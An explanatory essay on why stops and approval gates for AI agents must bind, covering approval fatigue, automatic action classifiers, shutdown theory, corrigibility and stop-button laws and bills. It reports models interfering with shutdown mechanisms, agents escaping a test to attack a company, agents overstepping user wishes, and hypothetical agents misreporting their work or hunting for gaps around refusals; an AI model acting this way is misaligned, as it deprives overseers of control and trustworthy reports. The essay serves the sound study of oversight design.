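Evidence from real work shows a similar but smaller effect. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared how the same people reviewed AI-written code changes early and late in their experience with them. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust alone. Even the experienced reviewers approved little more than a third of the AI-written changes, so code review had not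 become a formality the way permission prompts apparently have.

Prompts also fail for reasons other than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Even a careful user can't judge a command that runs a script if the prompt doesn't show the script's contents. A few reports involved both problems.

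### Why people disable the stops that protect them

People disable guards and prompts for much the same reason. A closed guard hinders a machine operator who needs to watch the cutting tool on every job, and a prompt interrupts a programmer on every command, but the accident that either would prevent may never happen. Disabling the stop saves time immediately and usually causes no harm, so the decision looks sound.

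Perez's count fits this explanation only in part. The 340 unused stops may include systems whose owners did not want to interrupt a working business, but the other 632 cases had no stop to switch off.

Making safeguards harder to disable, as 53.5% of DGUV's respondents wanted, is a poor remedy by itself when the work can't be done with the guard closed. Similarly, if the shop makes a manager approve every refund, including $4 for a late delivery, the manager will soon approve everything, and a stronger lock on the approval setting won't change that.

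### Remedies and how well they work

#### Asking less often

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many users of its coding agent. A separate AI model checks riskier actions, blocks those it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest proceed without asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

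In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check had missed.

Real mistakes are harder to detect. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. It blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so people have little reason to turn it off.

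Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical. Anthropic also makes the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption. The experiment is therefore the stronger evidence, and it supports the limited conclusion that an automatic check is better than a bored person at spotting obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

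The shop could use such a check for small refunds and keep the manager for large ones. A manager with three requests a day would plausibly read them properly, but none of these studies measured whether people pay more attention to the prompts that remain.

#### Setting limits instead of asking

A limit works even when nobody is paying attention. The payment company could refuse any refund above $500 from the agent's account, whatever the agent requests and however tired the manager is. Anthropic's automatic check has a few limits of this kind. It is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside service. It also ignores any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run any command, so an old permission of that kind can't disable the new check. The user can still leave auto mode and run the command by hand, so these limits restrain the agent more than the user.

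Limits can obstruct work too, so they work best where ordinary work rarely reaches them. Claude Code can run inside a sandbox, but Anthropic says the sandbox is hard to maintain because each new task may need new settings. If it blocks a tool the programmer needs, the programmer has the same reason to switch off the sandbox as a machine operator has to disable a guard.

#### Asking better questions

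*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action can be undone. A manager would then see "Send $180 to this customer; you cannot cancel this afterwards" instead of a program's name. This would help with the 31 reports in which the prompt did not show the effect on the user's files. It would not help people who have turned prompts off, and none of these studies tested it.

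#### Making it easy to carry on

Factories have tried to remove the reason for disabling a guard. KAN, a German commission that represents workplace safety in technical standards, describes one such attempt in *"Process observation" operating mode*. This setting lets trained workers watch a machine run with its guard open, under stricter rules and with control over who holds the key. KAN treats it as a last resort for jobs that nobody can do with the guard closed.

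KAN knew of no reported accidents with this kind of setting, but that is weak support for it unless we know how often people used it. One of the article's writers also chaired the group drafting the relevant standard. The British regulator objected that the setting did not make full use of the available technical protection. The evidence lacks a count of disabled guards before and after a factory introduced the setting.

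The Canadian study tested a checklist for finding out why workers might disable a guard. Five safety specialists tried it on 18 machines and gave it a satisfaction score of 82%. The score does not show whether workers left the guards alone afterwards.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people should be able to change an automated process briefly, after which it returns to normal by itself. This could help with guards that people disable for one task and never restore, because nobody would have to remember to switch them back on. Herrmann reasons from examples such as a self-parking car and offers no measurements, but the German inspectors' finding that most temporary changes outlasted the task gives the idea some support. In the shop, a manager could suspend the approval rule for a two-hour sale,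 and the rule would come back on when the sale ended.

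## Why human oversight depends on a stop that binds

If managers approve almost everything they see, a shop might ask why it should pay for a gate that nothing can bypass. The answer depends on what a person needs in order to oversee a process, and the argument has four steps:

1. A person oversees a process only if that person's decisions can change its outcome.
2. When an effect bypasses the interrupt, the person's decision no longer changes whether the effect happens.
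3. When the bypass is silent, the person doesn't know this and has no reason to try anything else.
4. The organisation still treats the person as the one who decided.

If an automated system can bypass a stop, the person overseeing it is responsible for something they do not control. When a shop's retry queue sends a $180 refund that the manager has refused, the customer gets the $180 just as if the manager had approved it.

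The third step does more damage than the second because a manager who sees "refused" won't try to get the money back, while one who can see the bypass may still recover it.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person does this effectively only if four conditions hold. A silent bypass breaks two of them:

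| Condition | What the overseer must have | The manager during a silent bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Refusing the refund does not stop it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | The screen shows the refund as stopped |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and carry it out | Unaffected |
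| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk, weighed against other people's interests | Unaffected |

A well-rested and conscientious manager can therefore still be an ineffective overseer, and more rest or motivation will not help. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system, such as a malfunctioning stop button. They distinguish these from real options that nobody would sensibly choose. Halting a whole production line for fun, for example, is foolish but does stop the line.

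Time pressure can also remove an overseer's causal power. Sterz and colleagues mention an overseer who has only a split second to override a decision. In Khan's tests of parallel branches, the overseer had no time because the effect occurred before anyone could answer.

The four conditions are matters of degree, which limits the argument. Suppose the retry queue resends a refused refund only when a network connection drops, so that the manager's "no" works 99 times in 100. The manager still has real power over most refunds, and the shop may reasonably accept the occasional failure. Step 2 applies to each effect separately, so one failed refusal does not make the manager's other decisions worthless. But the manager can't tell which refusal failed, so the shop needs another way to find it, such as comparing refusals with the payment company's records.

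### Control, responsibility and blame

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. The manager who refused the refund therefore isn't morally responsible for the refund by this definition. The developer who left the payment key where the queue could use it may be responsible if they understood the risk and could have prevented the refund. Several people can share moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions vary and may not match theirs.

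Philosophers had already worked on this problem in the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. If such a weapon kills civilians, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, which is known as the responsibility gap. Campaigners and governments responded by calling for "meaningful human control", but had no detailed theory of what it meant.

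In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system.

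The refund that bypassed the manager's refusal fails the first condition. The manager refused it because the customer had already received a refund for the same machine, and the retry queue does not respond to that reason. The shop may still be able to trace the payment to the developer, but not to the manager.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also explain why having a person present is not enough. A person may control one part of a process while a morally more important part runs without them, or may press a button whenever a light comes on because they have too little information to do anything else. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler could resume the treatment but, misled by the dose display, didn't know enough to use that power well.

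They argue that a highly autonomous system can remain under human control if its design meets the right conditions, even if a person does not approve every action. For example, a rule that automatically refuses a second refund for the same machine might reflect the manager's reasons better than the manager's own decisions do when she is tired. The argument for a binding stop applies when an organisation claims that a person decides. If the shop relies on an automatic rule instead, it should say so and not hold the manager responsible for each refund.

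When an automated system fails, the wrong person may be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents in automated systems and how the media covered them. Elish calls a person who is blamed for an action despite having had limited control over it a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral version protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation.

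A silent bypass makes it more likely that the manager will be blamed for a refund they refused, because their name is on the approval screen and no record shows the route the money took. If the payment company's statement lists the refund, the easiest explanation is that the manager clicked the wrong button. The shop may then send the manager for training and leave the queue as it is.

The manager may even accept the blame, because a silent bypass hides the fact that there was no choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those who had a choice. A manager who knew that the button did nothing would probably feel less responsible too. The experiment did not test silent bypasses, so their effect on blame is an inference.

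### Carey and Everitt's result

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the relation between an overseer and a machine a mathematical form. In their model, an AI system acts, a person sees some of what is happening and may request a shutdown, and the system responds. Write *H* = 0 for a request to shut down and *S* = 0 for an actual shutdown, which includes any helpers the system has started. *U* measures how good the outcome is for the person, with zero as neutral. They define three conditions:

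- **Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.** If the person requests a shutdown, it follows with certainty. The "do" means that we suppose the request is made, whatever the circumstances, so the condition also covers requests that the person never makes in practice.
- **Vigilance: if E[U | what the person sees] < E[U with S = 0 | what the person sees], then H = 0.** The person requests a shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse, on average, than shutting it down.
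- **Caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0.** On average, shutting the system down does not leave the person worse off than neutral.

Carey and Everitt prove that if all three conditions hold, the expected outcome is never worse than neutral. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant person requests a shutdown and the obedient system shuts down. In all other situations, what the system does is, on average, at least as good as shutting down. The overall average is therefore at least as good as the average after a shutdown, which is neutral or better under the caution condition.

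The third condition rules out a system that avoids shutdown by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would switch it off. Such a system would never have to disobey a shutdown order, because nobody would give one.

The first two conditions depend on each other. Suppose the shop receives ten refund requests, two of them fraudulent. An honest refund earns the shop $20 in goodwill, a fraudulent one costs it $180, and a refusal costs nothing.

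| | The gate works | Refunds bypass the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The manager refuses the two frauds | 8 × $20 = **$160** | $160 − $360 = **−$200** |
| The manager approves everything | $160 − $360 = **−$200** | $160 − $360 = **−$200** |

An attentive manager with a bypassed gate loses exactly as much as an inattentive manager with a working one. The shop has to repair both faults to get from −$200 to $160. A shop whose managers don't read still needs a working gate, even though it won't save money until they start, because their reading can't save money without it.

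A silent bypass also makes vigilance harder. Carey and Everitt calculate the expected outcome from what the system actually does, given what the person can see. If the screen often shows "stopped" while harmful refunds continue, a vigilant manager would have to keep requesting a shutdown despite the message. Few people would do that unless they already distrusted the screen.

Carey and Everitt's second theorem concerns people who change their minds. A system is "non-obstructive" if, after a change in what the person wants and does, the expected outcome is still at least as good as shutting down. The theorem shows that a system is non-obstructive under every change that leaves vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures that the person is vigilant. It does not require the system to be cautious, so a non-obstructive system can still make itself indispensable.

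One example is a chatbot that manipulates its user and disobeys requests, but works out what is good for the user and stops at the right times. The user does well until they simply want the chatbot to obey, and then they are worse off than if it were switched off. A system can make good decisions for people without leaving them in control.

These results set a target but do not measure how close any real system comes to it. The target is strict because obedience and vigilance must both hold with certainty, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short. Meeting the conditions also does not make a system useful. A manager who always requests a shutdown counts as vigilant, even though no customer ever gets a refund.

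### When people cannot correct the system

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. According to Perez's summary, Green concluded that these policies make using the algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform. People may accept a wrong answer because the machine is usually right, or override a correct one because they distrust the machine. Sterz and colleagues add that organisations often introduce these systems to make better decisions than human experts, then appoint the same experts to correct them.

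If Green is right, making the stop bind could even do harm, because a shop could advertise its verified gate as proof that people are in charge while its managers approve everything. The four-step argument doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that oversight needs a binding stop, not that having one is enough for good oversight.

Still, a stop that a system's actions can bypass is an extreme case of what Green criticises, since even a perfect overseer could not make the check work. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before policies rely on them to do so, and the shop could collect it for both the manager's review and the stop. It could mix ten simulated frauds into a week's refund requests, count how many the manager refuses, and count how many of those refusals prevent a simulated payment. If the manager refuses four of the ten and all four payments stay blocked,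 the stop works and the shop needs to improve the review.

There is also some evidence that people can do well when the task suits them. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a machine proposes a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the machine proceeds; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely.

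### A stop that nobody pressed

A working stop can also go unused. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his throat. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people passed in the next 22 minutes and two briefly tried to help. Nobody pressed the emergency button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

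Accounts differ on when someone called for help. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* says a passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes, while Infobae reports that nobody had contacted emergency services when the employee arrived. Either way, people who could have stopped the machine walked past it.

The passengers had the causal power to stop the escalator, but they may not have known about the button or realised how much danger McCluskey was in, and none of them had the job of watching the escalator. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note the emergency buttons at the top and bottom as they approach, which would help those who don't already know about them.

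After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. In July the same escalator trapped another person, and Perez reports that somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the rider just ahead pressed it, and the trapped person had a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but that rider was also close by when the fall happened, so we can't tell from two cases whether it did.

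Trained people also fail to use stops. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study which found that pilots break off the landing in only about 3% of unstable approaches to a runway, although the rules require it. These cases show that people may not use a stop even when it binds. But a campaign of this kind can only help if the button works. If the button had been disconnected, the escalator would have kept moving even if the rider in July had pressed it immediately.

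### Halting that does harm, and systems that stop themselves

An escalator's emergency stop also carries a risk, because it takes effect at once and can throw riders off balance. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and injure people. It put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

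Larger systems can be more dangerous to stop. Carey and Everitt mention software that runs an electricity network, where simply switching it off could put people at risk. They argue that a shutdown should ideally end the system's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user, and their condition of caution is meant to ensure this. If stopping the system causes a blackout, the person may reasonably be afraid to order it, even if the system would obey perfectly.

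Some systems are safer if they stop themselves. In a chemical plant, sensors can trigger valves that bring the process to a safe state when the pressure crosses a limit, faster than an operator could react. Perez notes that certified flight-control systems can take control from the crew, and argues that oversight is the wrong starting point for laws about stopping because it relies on a person who may be the weakest part of the system.

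That is a good reason not to put a person at every stop. An automatic stop works well when designers know the danger in advance and can measure it, as with pressure in a tank. A manager's reason for refusing a refund, such as a customer's story that doesn't fit the photograph, is much harder to turn into a limit. An automatic stop also has to bind, because closing a valve on time won't stop the gas if it can flow through another pipe.

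### Smaller interventions

A full halt is often more than the person wants. Herrmann's approach, called intervenability, allows smaller, temporary changes. The driver of a self-parking car can pause it while a group of preschoolers walks past, and the car then finishes parking. The driver could also take over the steering for a moment, or tell the car to keep farther from a tree this time. A warehouse manager might change the quantity in one automatic order and leave the rest of the ordering system alone.

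People are less reluctant to intervene when the intervention is small. The shop's manager may hesitate to stop all customer service because of one odd refund, but will readily hold refunds for a single product for the afternoon. Herrmann does not want people to watch every step or correct the system constantly. If they have to, the organisation should change or replace the system.

In Herrmann's view, a well-designed intervention of this kind lets the user see the relevant part of the process and what they can do about it, and makes each action easy to start, finish and sometimes undo. This also gives the user some of the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require.

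Even a limited intervention works reliably only with complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every action the intervention is supposed to cover. If a manager lowers the refund limit from $200 to $50 but the retry queue never checks the limit, the queue can still send a $180 refund, even though the manager appears to have capped refunds at $50.

Some of Herrmann's interventions end after a set time, and the system returns to normal automatically. This suits a danger that passes by itself, such as children walking behind a car, but not a refund waiting for a decision. If the hold expires after 30 minutes and the refund goes out, nobody has approved it. The hold should end only when somebody decides or when the request lapses unpaid.

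### Who may override the interrupt

Some emergencies require an action to go ahead without the usual approval. Suppose the manager is in hospital, nobody else can approve refunds, and a supplier's recall means the shop has to repay dozens of customers by the end of the day. The shop needs an override, but an override that releases money without approval is also a way around the gate, like the account owner's power to create a new payment key.

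The shop can avoid part of this problem by building the override into the gate. Two named deputies could temporarily replace the missing manager, and the gate would check their approval as it checks the manager's. Every refund would still go through the gate. This doesn't help if the gate has crashed, so the shop may also keep a spare payment key. That key needs stricter protection because it creates a route around the gate.

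How the override works matters more than whether it exists. The shop in the table below handles three refunds an hour, ten hours a day, and every refund normally needs approval.

| | Silent override | Logged override with two people and a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the approval screen shows | "Waiting for approval" | "Approval rule off until 16:00", with two names |
| Who can start it | Anyone who has the spare key | Two people together |
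| Refunds without normal approval if nobody remembers to end it | About 1,260 in six weeks | About 6 in two hours |
| How the shop finds a mistake | A customer or an auditor happens to notice | Somebody checks six entries the next morning |

The silent override counts as a silent bypass, even if an honest employee opened it for a good reason. The manager returns, sees requests waiting for approval, and does not know the money has already been paid out.

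Each safeguard on the other override addresses a different problem. The log restores some of the manager's knowledge, provided that the people who open the override can't edit it, but it doesn't prevent a bad refund. Requiring two people makes abuse or a hasty mistake by one person harder. But two accounts give little protection if one administrator can reset both passwords, as Wu and colleagues showed with their example of three approvers and one help desk. The time limit protects against people forgetting to close the override. German machine operators who disabled a guard for one task often forgot to restore it.

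These safeguards can delay an emergency response, because the second person may be asleep. A hospital that needs an override to release medicine might let one doctor use it and require a second to review that use within the hour. The hospital would accept more risk of abuse because waiting could kill a patient. A shop that owes refunds can usually wait until morning for the second person's approval.

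Stopping should generally be easier than overriding a stop. The shop can let any employee put refunds on hold but require two people to release them, because an unnecessary hold usually causes only some delay. This rule doesn't apply where a halt is itself dangerous, as on an electricity network, and there the power to stop needs limits too.

### Willingness to stop

The evidence so far doesn't support relying on an agent's disposition to stop when people ask as the only safeguard. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with mechanisms meant to shut them down.

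Even an agent that is perfectly willing to stop would not be enough, because the retry queue would still send the refused refund. An agent may also obey the wrong person, like the one that shut itself down at a stranger's request.

Like Joshi, Perez treats a model's output as a request that a separate program carries out. Whoever controls that program can withdraw its credential or close its connection, regardless of what the model writes. Perez therefore argues that a stop must depend on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

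Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience fits this view because it depends on whether the shutdown happens, whatever the agent intended. In their model, a person's order can also shut the system down directly, without the agent deciding to comply. In a refund system, a gate that holds the only payment key can ensure that a refused refund is not paid.

A gate can't ensure vigilance in the same way. If the agent writes "machine arrived broken, photo checked" when it never looked at a photo, the manager may approve a refund they would refuse if they knew the truth. So an agent that doesn't deceive people or withhold information from them is still valuable, even when it can't release money by itself.

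Researchers call this broader kind of cooperation corrigibility. Soares and colleagues (2015), quoted by Carey and Everitt, require an agent to tolerate correction and preferably assist with it, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, and preserve their ability to shut it down. The agent should also repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it. An agent that reports such failures could tell the manager, "You refused this refund, but the payment company shows it as sent," and the bypass would no longer be silent.

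Training an agent to behave like this is difficult, and Carey and Everitt report that no algorithm proposed by 2023 met all of these requirements. One method, utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward when somebody asks it to shut down, so that it has no reason to prevent or provoke the request. But the agent then also has no reason to maintain a shutdown mechanism that it would use only while shutting down. That is another reason for the shop to have people who don't depend on the agent's cooperation maintain the gate.

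An agent's willingness to accept a refusal also matters where enforcement is incomplete. If an analyst overlooks one route to a refund, an agent determined to finish its task might find it, while an agent that accepts refusals will not look for it. Suppose the gate misses 1 refused refund in 100 and the agent ignores 1 refusal in 10. If these failures were independent, they would coincide once in 1,000 refusals, but an agent that searches for gaps makes them much less independent.

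A gate can block the agent's next action, but it can't make the agent finish an exchange properly or list the helpers it has started. Those jobs are easier if the agent cooperates, though the shop should still check the list against its own records. The shop can also rely less on the agent's honesty during approvals by showing the manager the customer's photo and the order record instead of the agent's summary of them.

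## What standards and laws require of a stop

The shop has so far been free to build its stop however it likes, or to leave it out, but makers of factory machines don't have that freedom. European law requires most machines to have an emergency stop and specifies what it must do, and technical standards specify how reliable it must be. Securities regulators have written comparable rules for trading software. The rules for AI are newer and mostly much vaguer.

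Standards and laws can be compared on four points: whether they require a stop to exist, whether the stop must take priority over the system's other functions, whether it must resist bypass, and whether anyone must test it.

### Machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires an emergency stop on most machines, except hand-held ones and those that a stop button would not make safer. The stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and must work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted.

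The Regulation also requires that, where machines work together, the stop controls can halt related equipment as well if it would be dangerous for that equipment to keep running. A production line would not comply if its emergency stop halted the conveyor but left a dangerous cutter turning. In Khan's tests, the approval pauses of agent frameworks similarly held one branch while another carried on.

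ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, adds that the stop overrides all other functions, though it must not disable protections such as a device for freeing a trapped person. It also sets a minimum reliability, called performance level c, which allows an average of fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. For a machine that runs all year, the upper limit is

**0.000003 failures per hour × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.026**

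or roughly a 2.6% chance per year that the stop function fails dangerously. Designers have to support such a figure with data on the components, the layout of the circuit and how well it detects its own faults. AECL offered no such support for its risk estimate for the Therac-25.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The comparison with the shop is only an analogy:

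| Category | What the machine does | A similar stop for the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Revoke every key at once |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled halt, then loses power | Let half-finished exchanges reach a safe point, then revoke the keys |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled halt and keeps its power | Suspend the scheduler and leave the keys valid |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can move again if its controls fail. The pause button in an agent framework is most like category 2, which is adequate for awaiting an approval but too weak for an emergency. IEC 60204-1 also requires functional tests of the finished equipment.

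ISO 14119, which covers the interlocks on guards, requires designers to work out why somebody might want to defeat an interlock and to remove the reason where they can, as well as to make the interlock harder to defeat. If a guard stays shut for so long that a fault could go unnoticed, the standard requires a test at least once a year, or once a month at the highest performance level. The German surveys of disabled guards showed that detailed rules don't guarantee a working safeguard.

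### Trading software

EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Execution is the commit point, because the function can't take back a completed trade. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Its compliance staff must either be able to use the function themselves or always be able to reach someone who can.

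Trading firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must test their arrangements for handling failures every year. Trading venues must also have a kill function that doesn't depend on a firm's software, so that they can cancel the firm's orders when that software cannot.

The US market access rule, under which the SEC penalised Knight Capital, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated, before they reach the market, but it doesn't mention a kill switch. The blocking controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so that a customer can't loosen them. The broker must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

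A gate of this kind would have served Knight better than a kill switch alone, because it would not have depended on staff deciding to act. The EU rules require both checks on orders before they are sent and a kill function.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess people's credit. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "intervene in the operation" of it or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the article would not apply to it.

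The article requires a stop that brings the system to a safe state. That condition is useful, but Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. The article also doesn't give the stop priority over other functions. A recital, which explains the law without creating a duty, says the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override. This covers an agent that resists a stop, but it doesn't clearly cover a separate retry queue that sends a refund after it was refused.

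The Act requires providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to test those systems, but it doesn't specifically require anyone to press the stop button and check that the effects stop. Perez notes that providers must assess the oversight measures in their technical documents and explain those measures to customers, but both duties apply before the system is in use.

Once a system is running, the Act divides control over stopping it. The human overseer can press the stop button, and the company using the system must suspend it if the company has reason to think it poses a risk. National authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market or disabled, but no public authority may press the stop button. Companies must report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on its kind. Perez finds that the Act sets out who must inform whom, but doesn't require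 anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

Responsibility can also move to a company with less control. If a shop puts its own name on a high-risk system made by someone else, the shop takes over the provider's duties. The original company may still run the model, but its remaining duty is mainly to help the shop prove that the system complies with the Act.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A main reason was that the European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the supporting technical standards. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is legally presumed to comply. Without such a standard, each provider has to decide for itself what a safe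 halt requires.

### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez reviewed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven. The seven are the EU AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws, one law from Vietnam and one from California.

The share depends partly on how one counts. The forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, which are so alike that Perez's own table puts them in one row. Counting them once would raise the share from 17.5% (seven of 40) to 25% (seven of 28). Perez also leaves out rules for particular activities, such as vehicle codes, so an AI system that drives a car may face a stopping rule that is missing from the count. The list also includes voluntary standards and company policies, which could not contain legally binding rules.

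Of the seven, only the EU AI Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law are aimed at a system in operation. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has changed the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everybody else.

China's 2023 rules let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct illegal content. Its 2026 rules for humanlike chatbots require the provider itself to limit or stop the service if it discovers a major security threat, and to keep the records.

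Under one Korean law, the head of any central government agency can ask for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company could be told to use a function it never had to build. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national law. It requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

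Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. No law in the review covers the servers, chips or power supply, and none provides for stopping an agent at several places at once. The shop's product recall would need such a stop, because its helpers and bookings are spread across several companies' computers.

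Company policies do little to fill the gap. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have frameworks that provide for delaying or withholding a model's development or release, but Perez found no commitment in them to being able to interrupt a model already in use. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closer. It requires developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the shutdown would take to reach every endpoint, but it doesn't require them to build an off switch.

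### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several new proposals on stopping AI followed. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

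The bill covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. So the shop would have no duties under it, though the company that supplies its model might.

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to turn these requirements into rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. The bill does not specify how fast a stop must work, what it must override or how to deal with actions the model has already started. For example, the shop's voucher helper can still work through its list after the supplier stops the model.

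According to the sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), companies would have to be able to slow a system down as well as stop it. But the bill itself only requires the department to consider mandating gradual measures, such as slowing a model or moving its users to an earlier version.

If the department decides that a "covered incident" has occurred, it may order the company to act. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, even if nobody is hurt, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company has to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department then checks this by audit, inspection or other means. This independent check improves on the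 EU AI Act, but it comes after an emergency, and the bill doesn't require a company to show beforehand that its switch works.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The press release still presents the bill as an answer to that attack. The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain the mismatch. As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Representative Ted Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

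Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power covers development, so it wouldn't necessarily stop an agent that is already running.

### California's plan

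In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. In September 2026 he reopened the question with an executive order that asked officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. The order did not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

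Their report recommends giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. It also recommends that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes this second recommendation as a duty to develop "verified" containment protocols. The federal bill does not require a demonstration before an emergency. How much a demonstration proves would depend on the test. Switching off a model in a laboratory is little evidence that a customer's software would also stop sending vouchers.

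None of this is law yet. Newsom said in late November that the administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

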